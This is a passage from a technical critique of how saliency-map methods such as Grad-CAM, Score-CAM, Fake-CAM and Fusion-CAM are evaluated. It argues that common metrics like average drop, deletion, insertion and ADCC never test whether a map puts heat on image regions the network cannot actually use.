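| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 9.52 | 47.00 |
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 32.87 | 35.70 |

Fake-CAM beats every real method on average drop and average increase. It scores poorly on deletion, but well ahead of Grad-CAM on insertion. Fake-CAM also had the best average drop on all the other networks Poppi and colleagues tried. They write that the same is true of average increase, but Score-CAM was ahead on two of the six networks, for example by 47.93% to 43.98% on ResNet-101.

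On the masked VGG16, Fake-CAM would put about as much heat in the dead zone as a uniform map, with $\mu$ close to 49, but its average drop would still be close to zero. Grad-CAM++ is a less extreme case. It has a much better average drop than Grad-CAM on an ordinary VGG16 but puts more heat in the dead zone of the masked one.

Poppi and colleagues proposed a combined score, ADCC, which also includes complexity and coherency. Complexity is the total amount of heat. Coherency is the correlation between a heatmap and a second one computed from the image multiplied by the first. Fake-CAM scores only 0.01 out of 100 on ADCC because its complexity is as high as possible.

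ADCC solves the problem of maps that cover everything, but it does not check whether they highlight the right regions. Its complexity term treats heat over an unseen animal the same as heat over a visible one. Its coherency term may even be higher when the map highlights an unseen animal, since that animal stays bright in the masked image and can activate the same feature maps again. Cai repeated the warning about Fake-CAM in 2025 and called for better measures, but still relied mainly on ADCC and two other confidence-based scores.

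### Practice in 2026

Ahmed and Syfullah used all four measures to choose between Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ for their sign-language network, with 200 test images and a random ordering of pixels as a control:

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop | 53.71% | 97.40% | – |
| Average increase | 7.50% | 0.50% | – |
| Deletion | 0.081 | 0.110 | 0.211 |
| Insertion | 0.888 | 0.774 | 0.605 |

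They also randomised the head and the last stage, after which the heatmaps became nearly uniform. This is more checking than many applied papers do, and the results support their choice of Grad-CAM over Grad-CAM++. But they conclude that the highlighted region is the evidence the network relies on, which beating a random order cannot establish. In the deletion example above, even the worst-placed false hot spot gives an area of 0.10, less than half that of their random control.

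Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, applied the same checks to a classifier of plant diseases, with less favourable results. The deletion areas for the two methods were 0.356 and 0.340, worse than 0.225 for random deletion. They attribute this to the leaf filling most of each picture, so that plenty of diseased tissue remains after the most strongly highlighted patch is deleted. They therefore rely on average drop and on insertion, where the methods scored 0.932 and 0.925 against 0.902 for the control.

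Their explanation is plausible, since random deletion damages the texture of the whole leaf. But deletion would give a similar result if the maps highlighted the wrong places. The researchers also settled on the more favourable measures after seeing the results. One of these, average drop, hardly changes when a map highlights an unseen region. Neither paper reports an unseen-region test. The papers share two authors and most of their procedure, so they should count as one example of current practice.

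New methods can also have the blind spot built in. *Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026) combines Grad-CAM with Score-CAM. It removes the weakest 10% of the Grad-CAM map, multiplies the image by each map, and weights the maps by the resulting class scores. Average drop uses the same masking, so the method partly optimises a measure used to evaluate it. On ImageNet photographs, its average drop with ResNet50 was 13.25%, compared with 26.32% for Grad-CAM. It also had the best insertion score, but its deletion score was slightly worse than Grad-CAM's (19.26 against 18.23).

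The last step of Fusion-CAM compares two weighted maps, the combined one and Score-CAM's. Where their values are similar, the fused value is close to the higher one, because Dekdegue and colleagues treat agreement as a sign of reliable evidence. But Grad-CAM and Score-CAM both apply global weights to the same feature maps, so both can contain the same error. If the two weighted maps have values of 0.5 and 0.4 over an animal the network cannot see, the fused value is 0.495. On the masked VGG16, where Grad-CAM and Score-CAM both highlight the dead zone, Fusion-CAM would probably highlight it too.

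On ResNet50, Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM should give identical maps at the last layer, which is why Poppi and colleagues left XGrad-CAM out of their ResNet tests. But Dekdegue and colleagues report average drops of 26.32% for Grad-CAM and 22.53% for XGrad-CAM. They may have used another layer, or the software may have computed the methods differently. If the Grad-CAM maps did come from the last layer, Grad-CAM had the worst average drop of the seven methods even though it splits the score exactly.

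None of Dekdegue and colleagues' evaluation measures uses an unseen region. Eshghi and colleagues' August 2026 review lists the measures used across the field. They separate faithfulness from localisation and warn that a sharp map can be unfaithful. None of the nine measures they list, which range from deletion to weight randomisation, tests for heat on a part of the image that the network cannot use.
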